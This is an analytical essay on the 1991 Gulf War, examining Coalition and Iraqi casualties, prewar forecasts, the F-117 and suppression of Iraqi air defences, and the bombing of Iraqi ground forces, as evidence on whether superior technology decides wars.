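# The 1991 Gulf War as evidence on whether superior technology decides wars

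## The war of 1991 and the result to be explained

In the Gulf War of 1991, an alliance led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks. The alliance, known as the Coalition, included thirty-eight other countries and had 795,000 troops in the region at its peak. About 240 of them died in combat, roughly one in 3,300, against an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand that had months to prepare its defences. Almost nobody had predicted such low losses, and military analysts have argued about the causes ever since.

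In the 1990s the most popular explanation for the result was American technology. Many defence planners concluded that sensors, precision weapons and networks had changed the nature of war, a change they called the revolution in military affairs. Since 2024 writers on AI have also cited the war as evidence that a country with a lead in superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) would have a decisive military advantage. The war supports these arguments only to the extent that technology caused the result, and only for opponents who resemble the Iraqi army in the other ways that mattered.

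### From the invasion to the cease-fire

Iraq, under President Saddam Hussein, invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and its troops moved towards the border of Saudi Arabia. According to *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), the Pentagon's final report to Congress, American aircraft and paratroopers reached the region within hours of the order to deploy, while warships enforced United Nations sanctions on Iraqi trade. The purpose at first was to defend Saudi Arabia, but in November President George H. W. Bush ordered enough reinforcements for an attack. They included VII Corps, a heavily armoured force that the Army could move from Germany because the Soviet threat there had receded.

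The extra troops made a different plan possible. An early plan probably had one US Army corps and a Marine force attacking the Iraqis in Kuwait head-on, according to *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) by the Dupuy Institute, a research group that models combat losses. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, preferred to go round the Iraqi flank with two corps. The Bush administration approved his plan, partly because it feared the casualties of a frontal attack.

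Iraq had meanwhile filled Kuwait and the neighbouring part of southern Iraq, together the Kuwait theatre, with 43 divisions. According to *Victory Misunderstood*, by the defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996), 26 infantry divisions of conscripts held a prepared defensive belt at the front. Another 9 better army divisions, with tanks and other armour, were behind them, and 8 divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-equipped and most loyal troops, were well to the rear. American intelligence overestimated the whole force at about 545,000 men. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an independent study that the US Air Force commissioned and published in 1993, put it at no more than 336,000 in January 1991, because many units had never reached full strength and many soldiers were on leave.

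The air campaign began on 17 January, 38 days before the ground attack. Coalition aircraft crippled Iraq's air defences and parts of its command network early on, then spent more than a month bombing targets across Iraq and the Kuwait theatre almost unopposed. The Coalition lost 38 fixed-wing aircraft in more than 100,000 flights. Its pilots shot down 41 Iraqi aircraft and helicopters without a confirmed loss to an Iraqi plane. An Iraqi attack on the Saudi town of Khafji at the end of January failed. By the Survey's estimate, desertion and casualties had cut the Iraqi force to between 200,000 and 220,000 men by late February. About 2,000 of its tanks had survived the bombing.

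Iraq could no longer fly reconnaissance, so it did not see two US corps shift westwards until they stood opposite the far right of its line. On the morning of 24 February two Marine divisions attacked the defensive belt near the coast. The main attack came far to the west, where VII Corps and XVIII Corps drove into Iraq and swung round behind the Iraqi troops in Kuwait, a manoeuvre known as the "left hook". Some armoured units covered more than 250 miles in 100 hours.

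The conscripts on the border put up little resistance and surrendered in large numbers. By 26 February Coalition troops had reached Kuwait City, and the surviving Iraqis were trying to escape through Basra. Perhaps six divisions, three of them Republican Guard, took up positions to keep the route open. Unlike the conscripts, these troops fought, but VII Corps overran them in about 41 hours of battles, of which analysts have studied 73 Easting most closely. In all, VII Corps destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks, lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, and had 47 dead.

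The cease-fire took effect at 8 a.m. on 28 February. Kuwait was free, but the Iraqi government and many of its best troops survived. In *The Victor*, the Air Force historian Perry Jamieson (2015) cites a CIA study which concluded that almost half of the Republican Guard's major equipment had escaped destruction. Saddam Hussein turned his forces on the Shia and Kurdish uprisings that followed, killed an estimated 20,000 Shia, and believed he had won the war. Analysts try to explain the narrower, military victory over the Iraqi army in the Kuwait theatre.

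### The dead on each side

Of the 240 Coalition dead, 148 were Americans. Some writers give higher totals because they include deaths outside combat. The official accounting in the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) lists another 235 American deaths in non-hostile circumstances, for an American total of 383. This is why Brookings' *Counting Casualties* puts American losses at just under 400.

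An army's loss rate is its deaths divided by the number of its troops engaged. For the Coalition, 240 deaths among 795,000 troops gives 0.03 per cent, or about one in 3,300. According to *The Perfect Enemy* (1995), by the political scientist John Mueller, 795,000 was the Coalition's peak strength, and the comparable figure for the start of the war was 605,000, which would make the rate one in 2,500. *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, by the historian Carter Malkasian, gives a rate of one in 3,700, which fits the American forces alone. The totals of 795,000 and 605,000 both include everyone who drove supplies, repaired vehicles or staffed hospitals, many of whom never came within range of an Iraqi gun. The rate for the fighting troops would be higher, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

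Biddle compares the Coalition's death rate with those of earlier victories. Israel lost more than ten times as many soldiers, relative to its numbers, in the Six-Day War of 1967, and again in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1982. Germany lost more than twenty times as many in Poland in 1939 and in France in 1940. Biddle puts the rate for the US Marines who stormed the Pacific island of Tarawa in 1943 at about a thousand times the Coalition's. That looks too high, because it would mean that nearly a third of the attackers died. The usual count is about 1,000 dead from a division of some 18,000 Marines, or one in 18, which is still almost two hundred times the Coalition's rate.

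Excluding support troops would raise the Coalition's loss rate, but it would match Israel's in 1967 only if fewer than 80,000 of the Coalition's 795,000 troops fought, even with all Israeli troops still counted. Eighty thousand is about five American divisions, and the Coalition attacked with more than five. The comparison with 1967 probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, but the difference is real.

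Iraqi losses are much less certain. American commanders, mindful of Vietnam, refused to publish body counts, and nobody knew how many Iraqis had been there to begin with. The defence researcher Carl Conetta (2003), in *The Wages of War*, built up an estimate from parts:

- Captured Iraqi officers reported that bombing had killed on average 2.5 per cent of their units, which on a base of 360,000 troops makes 9,000 dead.
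- More than 2,000 airfields, depots and other fixed sites also came under air attack. Conetta assumed between 1.5 and 3 deaths at each, or 3,000 to 6,000 altogether. This is the softest part of the sum.
- For the ground fighting he extrapolated from a few carefully reconstructed battles and arrived at 8,000 to 10,500. The Air Power Survey's staff thought the number could easily have been as high as 10,000.

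Conetta estimates that 20,000 to 26,000 Iraqi military personnel died, along with about 3,500 civilians. Mueller thinks that probably no more than a few thousand Iraqi soldiers died. One early account claimed that tens of thousands died on the roads out of Kuwait City alone, but Conetta rejects this because he estimates that only about 10,000 people were in those convoys. His figures imply that 80 to 110 Iraqi soldiers died for each Coalition soldier killed in combat. Mueller's estimate implies a ratio closer to ten or twenty to one, which makes the war look more like a mass flight than a slaughter but doesn't change the Coalition's own loss rate.

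### What the forecasters expected

In September 1990 the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* published what it described as an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded. Army personnel planners planned for about 40,000 total losses, and as late as mid-February they forecast 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Was Ready for 20,000 Casualties* (1991) reports that Schwarzkopf later told a Senate committee that the worst case had been 20,000 killed and wounded, and that 18,000 hospital beds had been ready. In the war, 148 Americans were killed in action and 467 were wounded.

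Independent analysts also made forecasts. Those below come from the Dupuy Institute's review, the Los Angeles Times (1990), and the Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991), which appeared three days after the cease-fire and included several forecasters' explanations of their errors. Each multiple is the forecast divided by 148.

| Forecaster | American dead forecast | Multiple of the actual 148 |
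|---|---|---|
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist, January 1991 | fewer than 1,000 | under 7 |
| Barry Posen, political scientist, November 1990 | 1,000 (lower case) | 7 |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution, December 1990 | 1,049 to 4,136 | 7 to 28 |
| Trevor Dupuy, retired colonel and combat modeller, late 1990 | at least 1,300 | at least 9 |
| Medical staff of US Central Command, December 1990 | 7,000 | 47 |
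| Gene La Rocque, Center for Defense Information, November 1990 | about 10,000 | 68 |

According to Biddle, the best published forecast was too high by a factor of three, the next best by a factor of six, and most by a factor of more than ten. Some official projections were reportedly too high by a factor of more than 200. He counts every published forecast as a radical overestimate, which is a little unfair to Mearsheimer, whose "fewer than 1,000" was an upper limit that proved correct.

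Some of the forecasts were based on a different campaign from the one fought. La Rocque's organisation assumed a drive all the way to Baghdad. Dupuy's team considered a long bombardment and a flanking attack, and recommended something close to what happened, but never published a casualty estimate for the combination. Nobody foresaw 38 days of bombing. Dupuy also assumed that 480,000 Iraqis would face 435,000 Coalition ground troops, but the actual numbers were nearer 336,000 and 540,000. The Army officer Aaron Anderson, in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, traces the Army planners' overestimates to their reliance on AirLand Battle, the fighting doctrine of the period.

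Dupuy wrote in a March 1991 post-mortem that he thought he had underrated the effect of the bombing, how surprised the Iraqis were, and the margin by which Coalition troops outfought them. Epstein blamed his inputs. He told the Seattle Times that the Iraqis had not resisted, and that "if war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." Edward Luttwak, a strategist who had warned of thousands of dead in a ground attack, said he had never given his real forecast, because he had been arguing for reliance on air power. The prewar numbers are therefore an imperfect measure of what informed people believed.

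### Victory, speed and low losses

The forecasts are more useful for showing which parts of the result were surprising, and the Coalition's victory was not one of them. Epstein told reporters in September 1990 that the United States would win, but that it would be "very bloody and very expensive" (Los Angeles Times, 1990). An unnamed American general told the Washington Post in January that defeat was conceivable, but none of the forecasters in the table expected it. The Coalition controlled the sea from the start and the air almost from the start, and Iraq had almost no foreign support. Any one of several causes would probably have produced the victory alone, so it is poor evidence for the importance of any of them.

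The speed of the ground war was more of a surprise. American commanders expected two weeks of ground fighting and four more of mopping up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Hails Gulf Victory but Admits Lapses*. Posen allowed about 20 days and Epstein 15 to 21. The ground war took four days. But it followed more than five weeks of bombing, and the length of the whole war was close to what Dupuy's team had anticipated. Virtually all the independent forecasters had expected a short, decisive war, according to Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam*. An account of the speed mainly has to explain why the border infantry gave up and how tank columns could travel so far so fast.

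The Coalition's low losses are the hard part of the result to explain. A quick victory can still bring many casualties, as the German campaigns of 1939 and 1940 show, and VII Corps faced troops who fired back from prepared positions. Most claims that technology was decisive in 1991 rest on the loss rate, since the Coalition could plausibly have won without its newest weapons, and perhaps quickly.

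Explanations of the result differ. Advocates of air power hold that stealth aircraft, which radar detects only at short range, and precision-guided weapons, which steer to their targets after release, broke the Iraqi army's equipment and will to fight before the ground troops met it. Others credit the American M1A1 tank, whose thermal sight, which detects heat, let its crew find and hit Iraqi tanks at ranges where the Iraqis could not hit back. Others argue that the left hook spared the Coalition a costly frontal assault. Mueller attributes the result to inept Iraqi leaders and to Iraqi soldiers who had little or no intention of fighting. Another explanation is that the Coalition heavily outnumbered the Iraqis who were actually present. *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* also cites the open desert, the months the Coalition had to prepare, and the enemy's isolation. American Heritage's *From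 Saigon to Desert Storm* gives much of the credit to the American forces' recruiting and training reforms after Vietnam.

Biddle thinks that none of these explains the result, either alone or added together. He argues for an interaction effect, in which the effect of one cause depends on whether another is present. In his account, the new weapons kept Coalition losses so low because the Iraqis made serious mistakes and the Coalition's troops had the skill to exploit them.

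## Stealth aircraft and the defeat of Iraq's air defences

The long bombing campaign and the unseen shift westwards were possible because Iraq lost control of its airspace in the first week. Many accounts give much of the credit to the F-117, an American stealth attack aircraft. Shultz and Pfaltzgraff (1992), in *The Future of Air Power in the Aftermath of the Gulf War*, which grew out of a conference held five weeks after the cease-fire, already called air power's effect on the war decisive.

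The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, later checked claims about the F-117 and other weapons against wartime records. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) is the public version of that evaluation.

### Iraq's air defence network

In an air defence network, early-warning radars search the sky at long range and report to a control centre for their sector. Officers there combine the reports into one picture and assign each intruder to fighters or to a missile battery. The battery tracks its target with its own, more precise radar, which also guides the missile. Gunners can aim antiaircraft guns and heat-seeking shoulder-fired missiles by eye, without radar or a control centre, but these weapons only threaten aircraft that fly fairly low.

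A national operations centre in Baghdad oversaw Iraq's sector centres, which in turn oversaw 16 smaller intercept centres. KARI, a computerised command system built by the French firm Thomson-CSF, linked them. According to the air defence officer Mandeep Singh, in *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, KARI could manage only 20 to 40 hostile aircraft. Iraq expected raids from Israel and Iran, so its 500 or more radars covered the west and east better than the south, where most of the Coalition's aircraft came from.

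Iraq's surface-to-air missiles were old. The SA-2, a Soviet type that North Vietnam had used, had the longest range, 27 miles, while the Franco-German Roland could reach only 3.5 miles. Iraq put 58 of its roughly 120 batteries around Baghdad. To strengthen the defences of such places, it took SA-6 batteries, its best, away from the army at the front. It had also captured American-made HAWK missiles in Kuwait, but nobody in Iraq knew how to operate them.

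The U.S. Air Force's *Reaching Globally, Reaching Powerfully* (1991) described Baghdad's defences as seven times as dense as Hanoi's in 1972, and denser than those of any target in Eastern Europe during the Cold War. But density reflects only the number of weapons, and most of these were 1960s and 1970s designs. US Navy analysts had made a better assessment in December 1990, predicting that the Iraqi command organisation would probably not function well under a concerted air attack. GAO likewise concluded that the network was neither robust nor modern, because an attacker could disrupt it by hitting a fairly small number of key points.

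### How stealth shortens a radar's range

A radar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. The pulse spreads as it travels, so the power that reaches an aircraft falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads in the same way on its return, so the power that gets back to the radar falls with the fourth power of the distance. The echo's strength is also proportional to the aircraft's radar cross-section, which is the size of a simple reflector that would return the same echo. With P for the returning power, σ for the cross-section, R for the distance and k for the qualities of the radar itself:

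P = kσ / R⁴

The radar needs some minimum power to pick out the echo. Setting P to that minimum and solving for R shows that the detection range is proportional to the fourth root of σ.

The F-117's designers reduced its radar cross-section with flat panels, angled to reflect the pulse away from the radar, and with coatings that absorb part of it. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, so small reductions are nearly useless, and even halving the cross-section shortens the range by only 16 per cent. The F-117's true cross-section is secret, but if it were a ten-thousandth of an ordinary fighter's, the detection range would be a tenth as long. A radar that could detect the fighter at 200 kilometres would detect the F-117 at 20, and at 900 kilometres an hour the warning time would fall from 13 minutes to 80 seconds. The area that the radar covers would shrink to a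 hundredth, opening gaps between radars whose coverage used to overlap. To recover the lost range by power alone, the defender would need a transmitter 10,000 times as powerful.

Radar can still detect stealth aircraft. Their shape hides them less well from radars with wavelengths of a metre or more, and Singh notes that Iraq had a few such sets with a limited ability to detect the F-117. (Serbian crews used one of the same type when they shot down an F-117 in 1999.) F-117 pilots therefore flew only at night, avoided using radio and active sensors such as radar, and followed individual routes planned around the known threats near each target. Planning these routes required good intelligence about where the Iraqi radars were.

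### The first night

The attack began at 2.38 a.m. on 17 January, when American helicopters destroyed two early-warning radars, opening a corridor 30 kilometres wide. By Singh's account, eight F-15E bombers then attacked a local control centre, and three EF-111s flew ahead of the F-117 stealth aircraft. The EF-111s carried jammers, transmitters that hide an aircraft's radar echo in radio noise. Jamming and stealth reinforce each other because a fainter echo takes less noise to hide.

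Seventeen F-117s had orders to drop 27 laser-guided bombs on 15 air defence targets. Their pilots did not release five of the bombs, missed with five, and reported hits with 17. The reported hits were on nine of the 15 targets, which did not include the national operations centre in Baghdad. The Defense Intelligence Agency assessed the damage to 11 of the 15 and judged that eight needed another attack.

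The Navy fired about 100 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first 24 hours, mainly at government, communications and electricity sites. Tomahawks put no pilot at risk, but they carry a fairly small warhead. Two hit the national operations centre and left only small craters in its 11-foot-thick reinforced concrete roof.

The Coalition also sent in decoys, which were small drones and gliders that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. Iraqi crews who switched on their missile radars to engage the decoys revealed their positions to aircraft armed with HARMs, missiles that home on a radar's transmissions. About half of the 75 HARMs that F/A-18s fired that night hit their targets, according to a history that Singh cites. GAO counted 167 aircraft other than F-117s that attacked air defence targets on the first night.

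Lockheed, which built the F-117, claimed after the war that its aircraft had "collapsed" the Iraqi air defence system that night, but American intelligence officers described the network in their summary for the third day as crippled and still passing information. By the fifth day they considered it "down but not out".

### Silent radars and the move to medium altitude

After the first few nights, Iraqi missile crews who switched on their radar were likely to attract a HARM anti-radar missile, but they could not guide their own missiles without it. Many switched it on for only about 15 seconds at a time or fired without guidance. In the last eight days of the war, Iraq launched about 151 radar-guided missiles, and only two destroyed or damaged an aircraft. The command network also broke up. After two weeks, only three of the 16 intercept centres were fully working, although crews improvised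 local networks with telephone lines and ground observers.

Guns and heat-seeking missiles gave off no signal for a HARM to follow, and the Coalition never suppressed them. Before the war American planners had thought them a lesser threat than radar-guided missiles, but they caused 61 of the 86 cases in which a Coalition aircraft was lost or damaged. These are GAO's figures:

| Cause | Aircraft lost | Aircraft damaged |
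|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missiles | 13 | 15 |
| Radar-guided missiles | 10 | 4 |
| Antiaircraft guns | 9 | 24 |
| Other or unknown | 6 | 5 |

Many Coalition crews had trained to attack at low level, and those who did so in the first three days suffered heavy losses by the standards of this war. Britain lost seven Tornado bombers, four of them at very low altitude in the first week. On the second day, or the fourth according to Singh, Brigadier General Buster Glosson, one of the senior planners, ordered aircraft to stay above about 12,000 feet. The number of aircraft lost or damaged fell from 6.2 a day in the first five days to about 1.5 a day afterwards.

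GAO could not separate the effect of the altitude order from that of the attacks on Iraqi radars. Flying high takes an aircraft out of reach of most guns but exposes it to radar-guided missiles, so the order made sense only because the Iraqis were keeping their radars off. Flying high also made unguided bombs much less accurate, which mattered a good deal for the bombing of the Iraqi army.

### The F-117's record

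According to *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War*, F-117s dropped 2,040 bombs and hit the target with 1,634, or 80 per cent. The Gulf War Air Power Survey gave the same rate. GAO checked the F-117 wing's database and found that 535 of 1,677 reported hits, nearly a third, had no supporting video or conflicted with other entries. In 96 cases the only evidence was the pilot's report. In 360 cases the wing had counted a hit but recorded that the bomb missed its aim point, by as much as 164 metres. In training, the wing had called a miss of more than three feet a gross error, but in wartime it counted a bomb as a hit if it had probably harmed the enemy.

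The hit rate is about 55 per cent if none of the doubtful hits were real, and just under 70 per cent if half of them were. The lower figure is a worst case, because half of the recorded misses were by less than five metres, close enough to wreck a radar if not a concrete shelter.

Weather made a larger difference. The wing planned 2,271 strikes, but pilots dropped no bombs in a quarter of them, usually because cloud hid the target or would have blocked the laser. GAO therefore put the chance that a planned strike would hit its target at between 41 and 60 per cent. The weather was the region's worst in 14 years, but most other places are cloudier. The cloud ceiling over Baghdad is at or below 3,000 feet for 9 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent at Osan in South Korea and 64 per cent at St Petersburg.

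The Pentagon replied that hitting with even two bombs in five was a "quantum leap" in accuracy. That is fair, but the accuracy came from laser-guided bombs. The F-111F, an older bomber without stealth, had a slightly higher hit rate against the same targets with the same kinds of bomb.

F-117s flew 1,788 of the 37,243 strikes by the nine types of aircraft that GAO compared, or about 5 per cent. They took part in successful attacks on 122 strategic targets, more than any other type. The F-16 was next with 67, although it flew more than six times as many strikes, mostly against other kinds of target. Lockheed advertised that F-117s made up less than 2.5 per cent of the Coalition's tactical aircraft and attacked 31 per cent of the first day's targets. GAO objected that the 2.5 per cent was a share of all aircraft, including those that could not drop bombs. F-117s made up 32 per cent of the American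 aircraft that could deliver laser-guided bombs against hardened targets, and they had orders to attack 35 per cent of the first day's strategic targets, roughly the share one would expect from their numbers.

#### Survival over Baghdad

Iraq never hit an F-117 in 1,788 strikes. At the average rate of 1.7 aircraft lost or damaged per 1,000 strikes, the expected number was about three, and the chance of none was about one in twenty. GAO mistakenly argued that the F-117's record proved little because the most likely number at that rate was zero. Its argument does work for aircraft shot down, since the expected number of losses at the average American rate was less than one.

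GAO's comparison with other aircraft's night flights is better evidence. F-117s flew only at night and at medium altitude, conditions in which every type of aircraft was safer. A-10s and F-16s flew at least as many night strikes, and GAO found no record of the Iraqis hitting either type at night, although the time of day is missing for 25 of the 86 losses and damage cases. The F-117's record of never being hit is therefore only weak evidence that stealth protected it.

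The Air Force also claimed, incorrectly, that the F-117 was the only aircraft planners dared to send over central Baghdad. On the third day they sent 72 F-16s to the Baghdad area in daylight, eight of them against headquarters in the city. Iraqi missiles shot down two of the 72, and the planners ended large daylight raids there, which supports a weaker version of the claim. Other types went on attacking greater Baghdad at night with few or no losses.

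#### Support aircraft

Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, and Glosson told Congress that eight F-117s and two tankers could do the work of 16 ordinary bombers armed with laser-guided bombs, plus 39 support aircraft. GAO called the comparison anecdotal because it rested on two raids in the first week, and ordinary bombers needed much less support after that week. The F-117s also had more help than the generals implied. The Air Force conceded in late 1991 that jamming aircraft had sometimes assisted them. Pilots told GAO that Iraqi gunners occasionally opened fire before any bomb had fallen.

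Even so, occasional jamming is far less support than 39 aircraft, and this saving was probably stealth's largest real contribution. GAO could not settle the matter because the Pentagon denied it the records of how often the Iraqis detected F-117s.

#### Cost, and the manufacturers' claims

GAO concluded that expensive aircraft had not generally outperformed cheap ones. For each strategic target that an aircraft type helped to attack, it checked whether intelligence officers had judged the attack fully successful. The F-111F had 3.2 successes for each failure, the F-16 1.5 and the F-117 1.4. *GAO Launches a Dud*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial on the 1996 summary of these findings, declared that worse military advice was hard to imagine. The ratio has a serious weakness because planners preferred the F-117 for command, leadership and weapons sites, some of which were very hard to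 destroy. It therefore gives little idea of how F-16s would have done against the same targets.

GAO was on firmer ground with the manufacturers' advertising:

| Manufacturer and product | Claim | GAO's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments, Paveway III bomb guidance | "one target, one bomb" | In a sample of 20 targets, crews dropped at least two bombs on each, four on average and ten at most |
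| Grumman, A-6E bomber | Destroyed targets "in any weather, day or night" | Cloud, haze, smoke and humidity limited its sensors and laser |
| General Dynamics, F-16 | Any mission, whatever the weather | Bad weather hampered or ruled out its guided weapons |
| McDonnell Douglas, Tomahawk | "Incredible accuracy" | About as many missiles failed to reach the target area as hit their targets |

The Pentagon pointed out that a shelter or bridge often needs several bombs even when the first one hits, and GAO agreed. Crews also bombed some targets again because nobody had told them the earlier bombs had been enough. At one airfield a bunker took at least seven bombs, although the third and fourth had already done the required damage. GAO added that Pentagon officials' claims about these weapons had been no more accurate than the companies'.

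### Why the defences failed

The Coalition had nearly six months to study Iraq's air defence network, choose targets and rehearse. It then attacked with close to 1,600 American combat aircraft and hundreds of cruise missiles, against a command system that could handle a few dozen intruders. The Iraqis also made the attack easier by doing little jamming and mostly keeping their air force, the sixth largest in the world, out of combat. Crews flew 121 aircraft to Iran and hid others in shelters or among civilian buildings. A Soviet general, V. Gorbachev, blamed the operators more than the equipment, though he had an obvious interest in defending Soviet weapons.

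Without F-117s, the Coalition would have needed more jammers and escorts over Baghdad in the first nights and would probably have lost a few more aircraft. Iraq would very probably still have lost control of its airspace. But most of what replaced stealth would also have been advanced technology, including HARM anti-radar missiles, jammers, laser-guided bombs and sensors for night flying. Israel's air force won control of the air in 1967 without modern anti-radar missiles, jammers or laser-guided bombs, but its loss rate was about ten times the Coalition's. The air war is good evidence that a broad technology gap can save aircraft and pilots, at least against a defender as passive as Iraq, but much weaker evidence for the importance of stealth in particular.

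### Raids on leadership, electricity and weapons sites

Some planners hoped that bombing Iraq's government would make Saddam Hussein give in without a ground war. By the end of the campaign, American intelligence rated the attacks as successful on just over half of the leadership and communications targets it had assessed. But Saddam stayed in power, and he could still direct many of his forces by radio and other backup links. The Gulf War Air Power Survey found too little evidence to estimate, even roughly, how much the bombing had disrupted national communications.

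Some of the raids also relied on mistaken intelligence. Planners had listed a bunker in Baghdad's Amiriyah district as a command post, and when F-117s bombed it on 13 February, they killed hundreds of civilians sheltering inside. American commanders sharply restricted raids on the city afterwards.

The attacks on Iraq's electricity supply achieved their immediate aim, cutting generating capacity from about 9,500 megawatts to 2,500 within four days and eventually to about 1,000. The planners had meant to spare the generators so that Iraq could restore power soon after the war, but pilots hit them anyway. The Survey found no evidence that the blackouts made the regime less popular. Bombing also stopped most of Iraq's oil refining, but this had no significant effect on the army because its units had fuel for weeks.

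Strikes on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons sites had the highest success rate of any target category, at 76 per cent of the targets assessed. Yet the nuclear programme survived almost intact, because the planners knew of fewer than 15 per cent of its facilities. Iraq later admitted that it still had 150,000 chemical munitions and, in 1995, that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin on the eve of the war. The long search for mobile Scud missile launchers produced no confirmed kills. GAO still credits the bombing with an indirect success against the weapons programmes, because defeat forced Iraq to let in the United Nations inspectors who found much of what the planners had missed.

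## The bombing of the Iraqi army before the ground attack

More than half of the Coalition's air strikes targeted the Iraqi army in the Kuwait theatre. Schwarzkopf wanted aircraft to destroy half of that army's armour and artillery before his troops attacked. The commanders of his two US Army corps thought this would take about ten days of intensive strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The bombing lasted more than five weeks and met the goal for artillery, but not quite for tanks.

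The bombing of the Iraqi army started slowly because crews were busy with air defences and targets in Iraq. They made fewer than 1,000 flights against Iraqi field forces in the first week, according to an article on the battle of Khafji in Air & Space Forces Magazine. On 29 January, analysts still rated Iraqi units at between 81 and 99 per cent of full strength. Bad weather then delayed the strikes further, and the crews' early methods were not very accurate.

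### From grid squares to single tanks

Planners divided the Kuwait theatre into "kill boxes", squares 30 nautical miles (about 55 kilometres) on a side, and assigned each group of aircraft to a box for a set time. Pilots could attack any vehicle, gun or supply dump they found there. This kept aircraft out of one another's way, and planners did not need an up-to-date list of targets. But pilots had to search for dispersed and partly buried vehicles from 12,000 feet or higher, at several hundred miles an hour.

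Most of the aircraft carried unguided bombs, which are inaccurate from 12,000 feet. A bomb released in level flight at that height falls for about 27 seconds, even ignoring air resistance. If the aircraft's computer misjudges the aircraft's speed by one metre per second, the bomb lands about 27 metres from the target, and wind adds to the error. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks, which stopped most fragments from a near miss, so a bomb had to land within a few metres to destroy one. The first attacks by F-16s and B-52s on the Republican Guard achieved little.

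The Coalition made up for some of this inaccuracy with quantity. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War* (1996), American aircraft dropped 85 per cent of the daily bomb tonnage they had dropped on Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Only about 8 per cent of the bombs dropped in 1991 were guided.

Around the beginning of February, air commanders changed their methods. They sent A-10s, slow aircraft built to attack tanks, further behind the front, and used some of them for reconnaissance. Some F-16 pilots became "killer scouts", who patrolled the same areas every day, learned the terrain and directed other aircraft to targets. Other F-16s began refuelling and rearming at a base closer to Kuwait, which gave their pilots more time to search.

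The most effective change was to attack single vehicles at night with laser-guided bombs. Airmen called this "tank plinking", after the pastime of shooting at tin cans. Tanks warmed up in the sun and cooled more slowly than the sand, so they showed up as bright spots on infrared sensors for hours after dark. An F-111F crew member kept a laser on a spot, and the bomb steered towards the reflected light. Each F-111F carried four 500-pound bombs, so it could attack four tanks in one flight. On the night of 13 February, 46 F-111Fs dropped 184 of these bombs, and their crews reported hits on 132 armoured vehicles.

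Tank plinking depended on control of the air, because crews had to stay near the target and keep a laser pointed at it until the bomb landed. It also depended on the weather, as the F-117s' raids did. Haze caused similar problems for the Maverick, a guided missile that A-10 and F-16 pilots fired at vehicles. Pilots had to lock the missile onto its target before launch, so planners checked the visibility forecast before deciding whether to load it.

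### Counting the destroyed vehicles

The date of the ground attack depended partly on how many Iraqi vehicles had been destroyed. Pilots often saw an explosion without knowing what they had hit, and the Iraqis put out dummy tanks. Army analysts in the theatre therefore counted only a third of the vehicles that A-10 pilots claimed, and half of those that crews with laser-guided bombs claimed. The CIA was stricter and counted a tank only if satellite photographs showed obvious wreckage. This method missed many kills, because a bomb can ruin a tank without leaving damage that a satellite can see. In February the CIA told the White House that it could confirm far fewer losses than Schwarzkopf's headquarters reported, but President Bush's advisers sided with Schwarzkopf.

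Biddle uses later figures from the Gulf War Air Power Survey:

| Iraqi equipment in the Kuwait theatre | Share lost to air attack |
|---|---|
| Artillery | just under 60 per cent |
| Tanks, all units | about 48 per cent |
| Armoured troop carriers | about 30 per cent |
| Tanks of the Republican Guard | under 24 per cent |

Iraq had about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles left on 24 February. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that it had about 3,850 tanks in the theatre before the bombing and lost about 1,850 of them to aircraft. *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* gives US Central Command's early estimate that air and ground attack together destroyed about 3,800 Iraqi tanks. That is almost certainly too high, since it would leave hardly any tanks, and almost half of the Republican Guard's major equipment escaped.

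Aircraft destroyed nearly all the tanks in some units and hardly any in others. The border infantry and the army's armoured divisions lost a much larger share of their tanks than the Republican Guard. If the Guard had a quarter of the tanks, for example, the other units must have lost about 56 per cent of theirs.

Biddle argues that even the surviving force was large by historical standards. Counting only the remains of five divisions known to have resisted VII Corps, it had at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles. The full 2,000 tanks would be about as many as Egypt had in 1973. If these Iraqis had killed as many attackers, relative to their numbers, as Arab armies did in 1967, Coalition losses would have been far higher.

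### Deserters and empty tanks

In March 1991 American officials estimated that bombing had caused 200,000 Iraqi soldiers to desert, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Bombing Caused 200,000 Iraqi Troops to Desert, U.S. Estimates*. The officials relied on prisoners' accounts and believed that some units had lost nearly half their men. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned that nobody could measure desertion precisely.

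The estimate of 200,000 deserters looks too high. By the Survey's figures, the Iraqi force shrank by no more than 136,000 men from all causes between January and late February. Subtracting the dead and wounded leaves perhaps 100,000 to 125,000 deserters. That is still about a third of the army, and more than ten times the 9,000 soldiers Conetta estimates the bombing killed in these units.

Desertion probably saved Coalition lives at the border. The attackers were most vulnerable while crossing the minefields and obstacles there, and American officers told the newspaper that many of the trenches defending those obstacles were empty. The officers attributed the desertions mostly to the bombing. Prisoners told them the same, although they had reason to blame the bombs rather than their own lack of commitment. Many of the conscripts had also been unwilling to fight before the bombing began.

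Bombing also changed the behaviour of soldiers who stayed. Tank crews could do almost nothing against aircraft, and they soon learned that vehicles were the main targets. According to Biddle, many units stopped keeping even a few men in their tanks to stand watch. A captured Iraqi general told interrogators that a tank had been a safe place to sleep in the war with Iran, but that his men would no longer go near one at night.

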